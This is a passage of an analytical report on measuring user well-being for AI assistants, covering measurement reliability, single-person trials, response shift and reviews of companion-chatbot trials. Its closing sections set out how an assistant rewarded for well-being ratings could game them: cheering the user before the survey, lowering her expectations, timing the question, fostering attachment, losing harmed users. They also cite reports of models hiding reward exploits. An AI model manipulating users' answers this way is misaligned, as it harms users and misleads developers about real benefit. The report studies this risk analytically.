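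One question can reach a reliability of 0.72, when the average of five reached only 0.48 among the students, because the two methods count different things as error. On the students' figures, any one of the five questions alone would reach only about 0.16. That method treats five feelings as measures of one underlying "positive feeling", so being happy without being relaxed counts as error. If researchers repeat the word "happy" instead, only inconsistent answers about happiness count as error. The developer should choose the method according to whether the assistant is supposed to improve the user's mood in general or one particular feeling.

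A statistical model can also estimate error without repeating anything. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Fatigue in Adults with Cerebral Palsy* used one that divides each rating into the person's mean, a part that carries over from one prompt to the next, and a remainder. The remainder includes error, but also any real feeling that passes before the next prompt, such as ten minutes of fury when prompts are several hours apart.

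Changing the look of the scale is unlikely to help much. In *Chasing consistency*, 1,398 people played a game that secretly repeated the same run of wins and losses, so the researchers could compare their feelings about identical events. The consistency of their ratings was moderate to good, and no type of rating scale did better than the others.

### Reliability over weeks and years

Researchers usually check a life satisfaction measure by asking the same people again after an interval. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The women's answers to a standard life satisfaction question correlated at 0.59 between the two interviews. Net affect (positive minus negative feeling), taken from a diary of the previous day, correlated at 0.64, even though the two diaries described different days.

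Such a correlation cannot separate error from real change. The two Wednesdays may have differed, so 0.64 probably understates how accurately the women described each one. But few people's lives change much in a fortnight, so error is likely to be the main reason the correlation for life satisfaction falls short of 1. *Stability and Change of Well Being* (Schimmack, Krause and colleagues, 2009) similarly found, using German data, that most of what was specific to one occasion in people's answers was random error.

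If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points across users and 41% of the variance is error, the error in one answer has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. In the invented example earlier in this report, the error was 1 point and the evening user's monthly answers had a within-person reliability of 20%. With an error of 1.3 points, that reliability would be 13%.

Life satisfaction does change over longer periods. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) combined many long-running studies and separated lasting influences, changing influences and error. Changing influences accounted for 42% to 56% of the reliable variance in life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect, compared with 17% in personality traits. Measures of affect contained more error than the others, which Anusic and Schimmack attribute to passing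 moods. Once they allowed for this error, affect was about as stable as life satisfaction.

Even daily feelings have a large stable part. *Day-To-Day Affect is Surprisingly Stable* followed a representative sample of Germans for two years and attributed between a third and a half of the variance in daily affect to lasting differences between people. These results make it reasonable to hope that an assistant could change a user's well-being, but they don't make that change easier to detect within three months.

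### When a change is too large to be error

The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed a simple test in 1991, for deciding whether a therapy patient had really improved. Their reliable change index divides the change in a person's score by the amount that error alone would typically produce:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / (s√2 × √(1 − r))

Here x₁ and x₂ are her two scores, s is the standard deviation across people, and r is the questionnaire's retest reliability. The √2 is there because both scores contain error. If RC is above 1.96 or below −1.96, measurement error is unlikely to explain the change, because error alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time.

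The five-statement life satisfaction questionnaire is scored from 5 to 35. If its standard deviation is 6.5 and its retest reliability is 0.80, the error in one score is 6.5 × √0.20 = 2.9 points, and the error in the difference between two scores is 2.9 × √2 = 4.1. One person's score must therefore change by 1.96 × 4.1, or about 8 points, before the developer can rule out error with 95% confidence. The evening user scored 20, labeled "neutral", so she would have to reach 28 or 29, well into the "satisfied" band. On a single question from 0 to 10, with the figures above, her score would have to change by about 3.5 points.

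She may have changed even if she fails the test. If her true score rose by 5 points, the measured rise would pass the 8-point mark only about 23% of the time. Passing the test also proves little when a developer tests many people. Among 1,000 users whose lives have stayed the same, about 50 will pass by chance, and the developer could mistake the roughly 25 whose scores rose for success stories.

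The result depends heavily on which reliability figure goes into the formula. For the drop in her relationships score from 6 to 4, a developer might use the alpha of 0.90 from the German study of VanderWeele's questionnaire. With a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is then 1.8 points, so the drop counts as real. But alpha measures how well the two questions agree on one day, while retest reliability measures how steady the answers are between days. If the retest reliability were 0.70, the threshold would be 3.0 points and the drop could easily be error. The drop is a reason to ask her about her friends, but the developer can't be confident it is real until someone measures the retest reliability.

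### Changes that matter to the user

A change can be too small to distinguish from measurement error and still matter to the user, or be distinguishable and not matter. To find the smallest change that matters, researchers often ask people whether they feel better, then look at how far the scores have moved among those who say "a little". Suppose such users typically gained 3 points on the life satisfaction questionnaire. A user could then gain 6 points, twice the smallest change that matters, and still fall short of the 8 points needed to distinguish her improvement from error.

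If errors are independent, averaging n answers from before the change and n from after divides the threshold by √n, so eight of each would bring it below 3 points. At one questionnaire a week, that takes about two months before the change and two months after. The errors won't be fully independent, because she will remember some of her earlier answers and a bad month can affect several questionnaires in a row.

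With enough data, a developer can also mistake a trivial change for an important one. Pooled ratings from a million users could clearly show that a new version raises mood by 0.02 points out of 10, which no user would notice or care about. The developer should decide on the smallest change worth having before looking at the results, preferably by asking users, because it is easy to argue afterwards that the observed effect was large enough.

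### A trial on one person

The developer can use the reliable change index to check whether a user's score has changed, but not whether the assistant caused the change. To test the assistant's effect, the developer can run a single-person trial. The developer randomly assigns each day to one of two versions of the assistant, perhaps one that reassures the user and one that challenges her, and compares her mood on the two kinds of day.

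The calculation is the same as for a trial with many users, with days in place of people. Suppose her daily mood has a standard deviation of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the days are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points, the developer needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.3)² = 392

days under each version, or more than two years in total. An effect of 0.6 points needs 98 days under each, about six and a half months. Doubling the effect cuts the time to a quarter, so a trial on one person is practical only for fairly large effects.

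Even perfect measurement would not remove all the noise from her daily scores. If half of their variance is measurement error, removing all of it would reduce the 392 days to 196. The other half comes from real changes in how she feels, caused by things like a deadline, a cold or a good evening with her sister. Those changes are also noise for someone trying to isolate the assistant's effect.

Days are not usually independent either. Moods tend to persist, so a bad Tuesday makes a bad Wednesday more likely. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Its effect depends on how the developer assigns versions to days. Comparing neighbouring days removes some of the noise because they resemble each other. If the developer pairs neighbouring days and randomly decides which day of each pair gets which version, a correlation of 0.3 between the two days reduces the 98 days to 69.

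But paired days are vulnerable to carry-over, where the effect of one version continues after the switch to the other. Suppose the challenging version improves her mood by 0.6 points and half of that benefit lasts through the next day. In the paired design, three-quarters of the reassuring days immediately follow a challenging one, so carry-over adds 0.225 points to the average reassuring day. The measured effect shrinks to 0.375 points, and the trial needs 176 days per version.

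The developer could use longer blocks to reduce carry-over, such as whole weeks with the first day of each discarded. But because measurements on nearby days are autocorrelated, the remaining six days contain less information than six independent days would.

| Design for a 0.6-point effect | Days under each version |
|---|---|
| Independent days, no carry-over | 98 |
| Pairs of days, correlation 0.3, no carry-over | 69 |
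| Pairs of days, correlation 0.3, half the benefit lasting one more day | 176 |
| Whole weeks, correlation 0.3, first day discarded | 189 |

The weekly design takes just over a year for both versions, but it estimates the full 0.6 points if carry-over ends within a day. Some of an assistant's most important effects carry over permanently. If the challenging version persuades her to have the talk with her partner, the effects of that talk will continue after the reassuring version returns on Monday. A single-person trial suits features whose effects stop soon after the developer switches them off, such as the length of replies or a reminder to go to bed. To test advice about leaving someone, the developer has to compare different users.

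She may also notice which version she is using. If she likes the warmer one, she may rate her days with it higher for that reason, and collecting more days of ratings won't correct this bias.

### When a rating changes its meaning

All these calculations assume that a 6 in June means the same as a 6 in January. Response shift breaks this assumption. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who study quality of life in illness, distinguished three forms in 1999. The evening user might change her standards, so that a relationship she once rated 6 now seems a 4. She might change her priorities and count friendship for more. Or, after months of discussing it with an assistant, she might change her idea of what a good relationship is.

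People can also change how they use the numbers while their standards stay the same. Some rarely give ratings outside 4 to 7, and others treat 10 as a normal good day. These habits distort one user's trend only if they change. Suppose the evening user gets tired of the survey and her ratings move toward the middle of the scale, each only 80% as far from 5 as before. A day she would have rated 8 becomes 7.4, and a day she would have rated 2 becomes 2.6. If the whole user base did this, happy users would seem to be getting worse and unhappy ones better, each by as much as the effect in the trial above.

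One remedy is the then-test. At the end of the period, the developer asks her to rate its beginning again, using her present standards. In the earlier example, she rated her life 6 on both occasions but, looking back, gave the first one a 3, so

- the recorded change is 6 − 6 = 0,
- the change by her present standards is 6 − 3 = 3,
- the estimated shift in standards is 3 − 6 = −3.

The weakness of a then-test is that it relies on the user's memory of her earlier state. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed in 1984 that students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. The course did not improve their grades. The students seem to have assumed that it worked and adjusted their memories to fit. The evening user could do the same, especially if the assistant has often told her how far she has come. If she did, a then-test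 would show progress even if she had not improved.

Anchoring vignettes don't rely on the user's memories of herself. She rates her own life and a short description of an invented person, then rates both again later. Suppose the description is of Anna, who has two close friends and quarrels with her husband every week. In January, the user gives both Anna and herself a 6. In June, she gives herself another 6 but gives Anna a 4. Her standards have apparently risen, which suggests that her life has improved even though her rating of it hasn't changed.

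The method works only if she judges Anna by the same standards as herself and understands the description the same way each time. Both are doubtful here. After leaving her own partner, she may imagine Anna's quarrels as much worse than the text implies. Vignettes were more convincing in the 2004 study by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues that made them well known. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The comparison reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same invented citizens.

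Calibration questions ask about things with a fixed answer. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues have had people rate, for example, how dark a circle looks. If the evening user's ratings of the same grey circle drift towards the middle of the scale over several months, her mood ratings may have drifted too, and the developer can rescale them to compensate. This method can detect a general habit of avoiding extreme numbers, but not a change in what she expects of a friend, because that wouldn't affect how grey the circle looks to her.

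None of these corrections is reliable enough to replace the original score, but a developer can record all of them and treat a disagreement as a reason to talk with the user. Correcting for some shifts may also be wrong. If a user now cares less about her career and more about her sister, a higher rating may reflect a real gain by her own values, and adjusting it to match her earlier priorities would hide that gain.

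### Applying group results to one person

Even with a perfect measure of change, findings about other people may not apply to a particular user. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses typing to show how a correlation across people can have the opposite sign within each of them. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, a developer might find that the users who talk to the assistant most are the loneliest, but it wouldn't follow that a particular user gets lonelier in the weeks when she talks to it more.

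Group results apply to individuals under a mathematical condition called ergodicity, which requires that everyone follows the same process and that its mean and variance stay constant over time. Peter Molenaar brought the idea to psychologists in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). According to MATILDA's online guide *Ergodicity in psychology*, he thought psychological processes were extremely unlikely to meet the condition and called for much more study of individuals over time. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell accept that some psychological processes are ergodic but consider them rare. An assistant that improves a user's well-being would itself violate the condition, because the user's mean well-being would change over time.

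Fisher and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters, using six existing datasets. In one, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days, and 43 of them had an anxiety disorder, depression or both. The researchers treated everyone's first answers as one group survey, everyone's second answers as another, and so on, and calculated correlations within each survey. They also used the same data to calculate these correlations within each person over time.

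The group correlations and the individual correlations had averages that agreed to some degree, but the variance was two to four times larger among individuals. A group correlation may therefore be roughly right for the average person and badly wrong for a particular one. The comparison may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because every group survey includes the same people, which makes the group correlations more alike. Autocorrelation also makes each person's own correlation less certain, so part of the spread among individuals could be chance.

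Group evidence is still useful for one user. If a randomised trial finds that the challenging version helps on average, that is a better starting point than a guess, and it may be all the developer has in the user's first month. The user's own data should count for more as they accumulate. How quickly this can happen depends on the measure, and the times for the five candidates differ by years. The times in the table are rough. For experienced affect and remembered experience, they assume a standard deviation of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and no autocorrelation or carry-over.

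| Proxy | What is known about reliability | Time needed to see change in one user |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced affect | Within-person reliability of 0.48 to 0.86 for several questions together; perhaps 0.73 for one | About 10 weeks of daily scores for a 1-point effect; over 6 months for 0.6 points |
| Remembered experience | Hard to estimate, since asking again later also tests her memory | The same number of episodes as days above, so 10 weeks only if she rates one every day |
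| Life satisfaction | Retest correlation of 0.59 over two weeks for one question | Two answers suffice only for a change of about 3.5 points out of 10; a half-point effect would take many years of monthly answers |
| Flourishing scale | In VanderWeele's questionnaire, the two questions in each domain agree with an alpha of 0.49 to 0.91; stability over time untested in the German study | Several months, and a 2-point change in one domain may still be error |
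| Stated regret or retrospective endorsement | Alpha usually 0.81 to 0.92 for medical decisions; the original validation did not test stability | Months to a year for a major decision, with no trend to follow; a few months for small choices that she makes repeatedly |

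## What trials of AI assistants found when they used several measures

Detecting a modest change in one user can take years of ratings. A trial with two thousand users can detect a much smaller average change within weeks, and if researchers measure every user in several ways, they can also check whether the measures agree. In trials so far, the measures have often disagreed. A developer could have called the same assistant a success or a waste of time, depending on what users were asked and when.

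### A month with a friendlier or colder assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, paid 2,028 UK adults to talk with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model's replies more or less relationship-seeking by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a fixed pattern of activity inside the model. The most relationship-seeking version joked, professed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and talked as if it wanted to get closer to the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

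The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones, with ratings from 0 to 100. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the advantage was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. Using only first-day ratings would have overestimated the advantage at the end of the month nearly threefold.

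Participants found the friendly versions no more helpful than the others. Over the month, the average difference in helpfulness was 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29). A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer either kind.

People who discussed personal matters rated their mood just before and just after each conversation. After adjusting for mood beforehand, Kirk and colleagues found that mood was 2.53 points higher after a conversation with a relationship-seeking version. At the end of the month, participants who had used those versions also rated their likelihood of seeking companionship from AI in future 5.83 points higher. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's manner had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

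Emotional and social health did not detectably improve. Before and after the month, participants answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, including the WHO-5. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to rule out an average difference of much more than one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20 points.

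Kirk and colleagues conclude that the improvement in mood was fleeting and did not lead to better health, but the health questionnaires could hardly have detected it. If each conversation raised a user's mood by 2.53 points out of 100 for a full hour, five conversations a week would raise her average mood over 112 waking hours by 0.11 points. That increase could be real, and a hedonist would count it, but still be too small to show up in a questionnaire about the past two weeks.

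People who discussed personal matters found the first conversation 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group (by 0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than people who had only one conversation, whereas the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that personal conversations took the place of something more beneficial and did no direct harm. This is plausible but uncertain, because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

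### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something she enjoys less and less. Liking is close to what Kahneman called instant utility, and wanting is close to decision utility. A developer who counts return visits is therefore mostly measuring wanting.

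Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging each conversation was. To measure wanting, they asked participants every Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking versions of the model. Agreement rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with those versions, even though people felt less and less understood by the model. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so part of it may be sadness about the ending rather than growing attachment.

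The researchers then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. They describe this group as showing signals of dependency, which is a stronger claim than the figure alone supports. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counts the same as a steep one. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

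The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fell into the group that wanted the AI more and liked it less, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. When Kirk and colleagues compared friendly conversations about personal matters with cold ones about policy, the difference was about one in 11, or roughly 9 points. These results suggest that a friendly manner makes the pattern more common, but not that a quarter of users are becoming dependent.

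The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, to leave at once or stay without extra pay to say goodbye to the model. The 44% who stayed had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left. Yet on average the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who did so, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, so a developer who treated every goodbye as a sign of affection would have misread some of them.

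### Advice that people followed

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. They followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. A developer who counted advice as successful whenever people acted on it would consider this an excellent result.

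Luettgau and colleagues also combined 90 questionnaire items into one well-being score, whose units are roughly standard deviations. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had gained 0.09 less than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 (interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). Both comparisons are with people who had a pleasant chat instead. A person who has spent 20 minutes on her worst problem may well feel worse than someone who has talked about gardening, even if the advice was good.

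Immediate feelings can therefore mislead in either direction. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, they made the friendly versions look better than the health scores did, while in the advice trial they made advice look worse than it did a few weeks later. Rewarding an assistant for the evening user's well-being at the end of each session could teach it to change the subject from her partner to her hobbies.

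Luettgau and colleagues also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" This resembles retrospective endorsement, though it asks about feelings rather than whether the person is glad to have had the advice. People who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't. Their well-being scores had also improved by 0.11 more at the follow-up. But followers in the hobby group showed the same one-point difference in ratings, and an improvement of 0.17. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may be those whose lives are already getting better, so a developer without a control group could easily have credited the advice for the improvement.

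Whether personalisation appeared to improve well-being depended on the comparison. Some participants used a version of GPT-4o that had access to their personal details, their questionnaire answers and background on the problem. They followed the advice slightly more often than people given impersonal advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. But they did no better than people who had talked about their hobbies; the difference was almost exactly zero, with an interval of ±0.06. A developer using only the first comparison could truthfully report that personalisation raised well-being.

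### Loneliness and everyday use

The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial that found worse outcomes among the heaviest users also randomly assigned participants to different ways of using a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these assignments had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness.

People's preferences about where to seek support can change before their loneliness does. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) describes a 28-day study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. Their preference for seeking support from other people fell by 10.3%, and their preference for seeking it from AI rose by 11.6%. A developer could read the rise as demand for the product, but the fall would be a warning to someone tracking relationships.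 Neither figure shows that people saw less of their friends.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

Trials published in 2026 have moved closer to ordinary use. One of them, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, covered 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The usual commercial measures would have counted these daily users as satisfied customers. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI for one day or two weeks and sampled their experience daily. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social contact.

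This trial is some of the most relevant evidence for a developer because it concerns people's own habits, not conversations that researchers arranged. But everyone in it was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excludes the people who depend on AI most or get the most out of it. The comparison also doesn't show which uses of ChatGPT produced the results.

A purpose-built tool had more favourable but mixed results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found that an AI well-being programme improved students' positive feelings but did not change their negative feelings. Loneliness fell in both the programme and control groups during the semester, as students got to know people, and fell slightly faster in the programme group. The standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04. Without a control group, the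 developer could have credited the programme with the whole fall in loneliness. Measuring only negative feelings would have made the programme seem ineffective.

Human company may also do better on long-term measures than on immediate ones. In a study by Li and colleagues, summarised by Metko in the newsletter BrainPost, AI lifted mood immediately, while contact with people did more to reduce loneliness over time.

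### The same trials under different measures

The table arranges the main results by the time between people using the assistant and researchers questioning them. The last column gives the conclusion a developer would probably draw from that result alone.

| When | Measure | Comparison | Result | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first conversation | Engaging, 0–100 | Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking against avoiding | +11 | Clear success |
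| After the twentieth conversation | Engaging, 0–100 | Same | +4 | Modest success |
| After each conversation for a month | Helpful, 0–100 | Same | +0.22, no clear difference | No advantage |
| After each conversation for a month | Mood, 0–100 | Same, personal topics only | +2.53 | Success |
| After one conversation | Combined well-being | Luettgau and colleagues: advice against hobbies | −0.09 | Failure |
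| 2 weeks | Loneliness | *AI Deactivation*: two weeks without AI against one day | Lower without AI | Failure |
| 2–3 weeks | Advice followed | Luettgau and colleagues: advice against hobbies | 75.6% against 59.5% | Success |
| 2–3 weeks | Combined well-being | Same | −0.02, no clear difference | No benefit |
| 2–3 weeks | Combined well-being | Personalised against impersonal advice | +0.05 | Small success |
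| 3 weeks | Social health | Guingrich and Graziano: Replika against word games | No significant difference | No effect |
| 4 weeks | Wish for AI companionship, 0–100 | Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking against avoiding | +5.83 | Success, if demand is the aim |
| 4 weeks | Emotional and social health | Same | 0.00 and +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference | No benefit |
| 4 weeks | Loneliness and related outcomes | Fang and colleagues: assigned ways of using a chatbot | No significant difference | No effect |
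| One semester | Positive and negative feelings | *AI for Proactive Mental Health*: programme against control | Positive improved, negative unchanged | Depends on which one the developer asks about |

The delay before measurement explains only part of the disagreement, since following advice looked good after weeks and well-being looked bad within minutes. The subject of the question seems to matter as much. Questions about the assistant itself, such as whether it was engaging or whether people wanted more of it, mostly got favourable answers, while questions about health and social life mostly showed little or no benefit. This is only a tendency, with helpfulness and mood as exceptions, but it is a good reason to include at least one question that doesn't mention the assistant.

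### How far the results apply

Both British trials kept participants by paying them. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus a bonus for each completed week, and 91% of those who started treatment reached the last session. This high retention makes the comparisons more reliable, but it doesn't show who would have come back without pay. Participants also chose from topics that the researchers supplied, whereas the evening user returns to the same quarrels because they matter to her. She may therefore gain more from an assistant than a paid volunteer does, or suffer more from a bad one.

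The trials were also short compared with the time over which the decisions that matter most to her play out. Longer studies lose participants or give up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and that less human contact probably linked the two. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't guarantee that the missing people were doing equally well. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with people a year after a five-week experiment to see who had developed problematic use, but only 89 of the people followed up had been in the group that talked to an assistant every day.

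The two British trials used models from 2024. Newer assistants may give better advice, and they may also be friendlier. Kirk and colleagues had an automated grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a steering strength of 0.28. In the trial, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at around 0.5, so models were moving towards the level with the strongest effects.

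An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose an assistant raises emotional health by 0.2 standard deviations in half its users and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average effect would be zero, and the standard deviation of scores would increase only from 1 to about 1.02, which researchers would probably miss.

Guingrich and Graziano asked participants to rate the chatbot's effect on their relationships on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, where 4 was neutral. If one person answers 2 and another answers 6, the average is 4, the same as if neither had noticed an effect. Guingrich and Graziano therefore also averaged how far each answer was from 4, which gives 2 in this example. This second measure can reveal effects that cancel out in the average, and it was higher among people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike. However, it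 doesn't distinguish help from harm, and people may be wrong about what caused a change.

Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm more directly. In each condition, about 6% to 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up, and talking about problems did not make this more common than talking about hobbies. This is reassuring about large harms from a single conversation, but the percentages could also be similar if advice harmed some users and protected about as many others.

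### The mood effect in one user

To find out whether she is one of the people who benefit, the evening user would need a trial of her own. Suppose her mood after a conversation has a standard deviation of 15 points from one evening to the next, and the friendly version raises it by 2.53 points, the average in Kirk and colleagues' trial. With the same sample-size formula as for other single-person trials, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires

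n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/2.53)² ≈ 550

conversations with each version. At one conversation an evening, that is three years. Kirk and colleagues could detect the effect in a month because they had about 800 people in this comparison, each with up to 20 conversations.

If her mood before each conversation correlated at 0.7 with her mood afterwards, recording it and adjusting for it would roughly halve the number of ratings she needs, to about 280 with each version, or a year and a half. However, the effect may not last that long. In the trial, the lift in mood shrank by 0.12 points per conversation with the friendly versions and by about 0.04 with the cold ones, so the gap narrowed by around 0.08 each time. If that continued, an advantage of 2.53 points would disappear after about 32 more conversations.

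## What goes wrong when the user's answers become the target

In the two British trials, the assistants behaved the same way however users rated them. When a developer trains an assistant to earn good ratings, the ratings affect how it behaves. The assistant can raise a user's ratings by making her life better, but that is often the slowest way to do it.

### Two ways to raise an answer

Suppose the evening user answers the life satisfaction question every Sunday, and the developer trains the assistant to raise her rating. The assistant can affect the rating along two causal paths:

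- assistant → her life → her answer
- assistant → her answer

An assistant can raise a user's well-being rating indirectly, by helping her sleep better or repair a friendship, or directly, by influencing her answer while her life stays the same. Both earn the same reward because the developer sees only the rating. The assistant can learn to influence her answers without planning to deceive her. If flattering replies happen to precede high ratings, training makes flattering replies more likely.

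Many of the distortions that researchers have found in well-being surveys could become direct paths.

- Mood at the time of asking: the assistant can cheer her up just before the question appears.
- Expectations: it can persuade her to expect less of her partner, so that the same behaviour disappoints her less.
- Comparison standards: it can mention people whose lives are worse than hers, or remind her how bad last year was.
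- Memory of the episode: it can close a distressing conversation warmly, or describe it the next day as a breakthrough.
- Choice of moment: if it controls when the question appears, it can wait for a good evening.
- Attachment to the asker: she may grow so fond of the assistant that she rates her life generously to make it look good.
- Who stays to answer: users whom the assistant harms may leave, and their answers then disappear from the average.

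Losing unhappy users is easy to overlook because nobody's answer changes. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. It helps half of them, who rate their lives at 7, and harms the other half, who rate theirs at 4, so the average is 5.5. If 300 of the harmed users leave, the average among the remaining 700 rises to 6.1, though nobody is better off.

The two paths aren't always easy to separate. A therapist may help a client expect less of a difficult parent, and the client may be better off for it. On a hedonist account, cheering the user up on Sunday morning benefits her while the cheerfulness lasts, but a developer would be wrong to read her rating as a judgement of her whole life. The improvement is probably more than a distortion of her answer if her rating would still be higher on another day, with someone else asking, or after she had learned what the assistant was doing.

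### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with later rewording this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing that version. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

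Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

In extremal Goodhart, pushing a measure to an extreme leads to conditions in which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, couples who quarrel less may generally be happier, but this may not hold for a user who never quarrels because she has stopped raising complaints.

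Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and breaks the measure's link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with the length of an AI's answers. Informative answers may be longer and better, but rewarding length makes answers longer without making them better. Similarly, people with close friends may tend to be in a good mood, but an assistant that lifts the evening user's mood doesn't give her any friends by doing so. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a variety called metric manipulation, in which someone changes the measure without affecting anything else, like a teacher who alters students' grades. An assistant does this when it influences the user's answer directly.

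In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An assistant rewarded for high ratings could do something similar, as could a product team whose bonuses depend on the ratings or a user who rates a version highly for fear of losing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate their reward in this way, but warned that later ones might not be. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, cites more recent evidence that language models exploit flaws in their reward on coding problems and hide that they are doing so.

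### Choosing the best of 1,000 policies

Simple arithmetic shows how large the regressional effect can be. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 policies, meaning versions of the assistant that respond in different ways, and keeps the one whose users give the highest average rating. Each policy's score is

score = benefit + error

Assume that benefit and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Both are measured in standard deviations of benefit across the policies. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

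If error varies as much as benefit, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The expected benefit of the winning policy is

winning score × Var(benefit) / (Var(benefit) + Var(error))

which is half of 4.6, or 2.3. If the error has nine times the variance of the benefit, the winning score rises to 3.24 × √10 = 10.2, but only a tenth of that is benefit.

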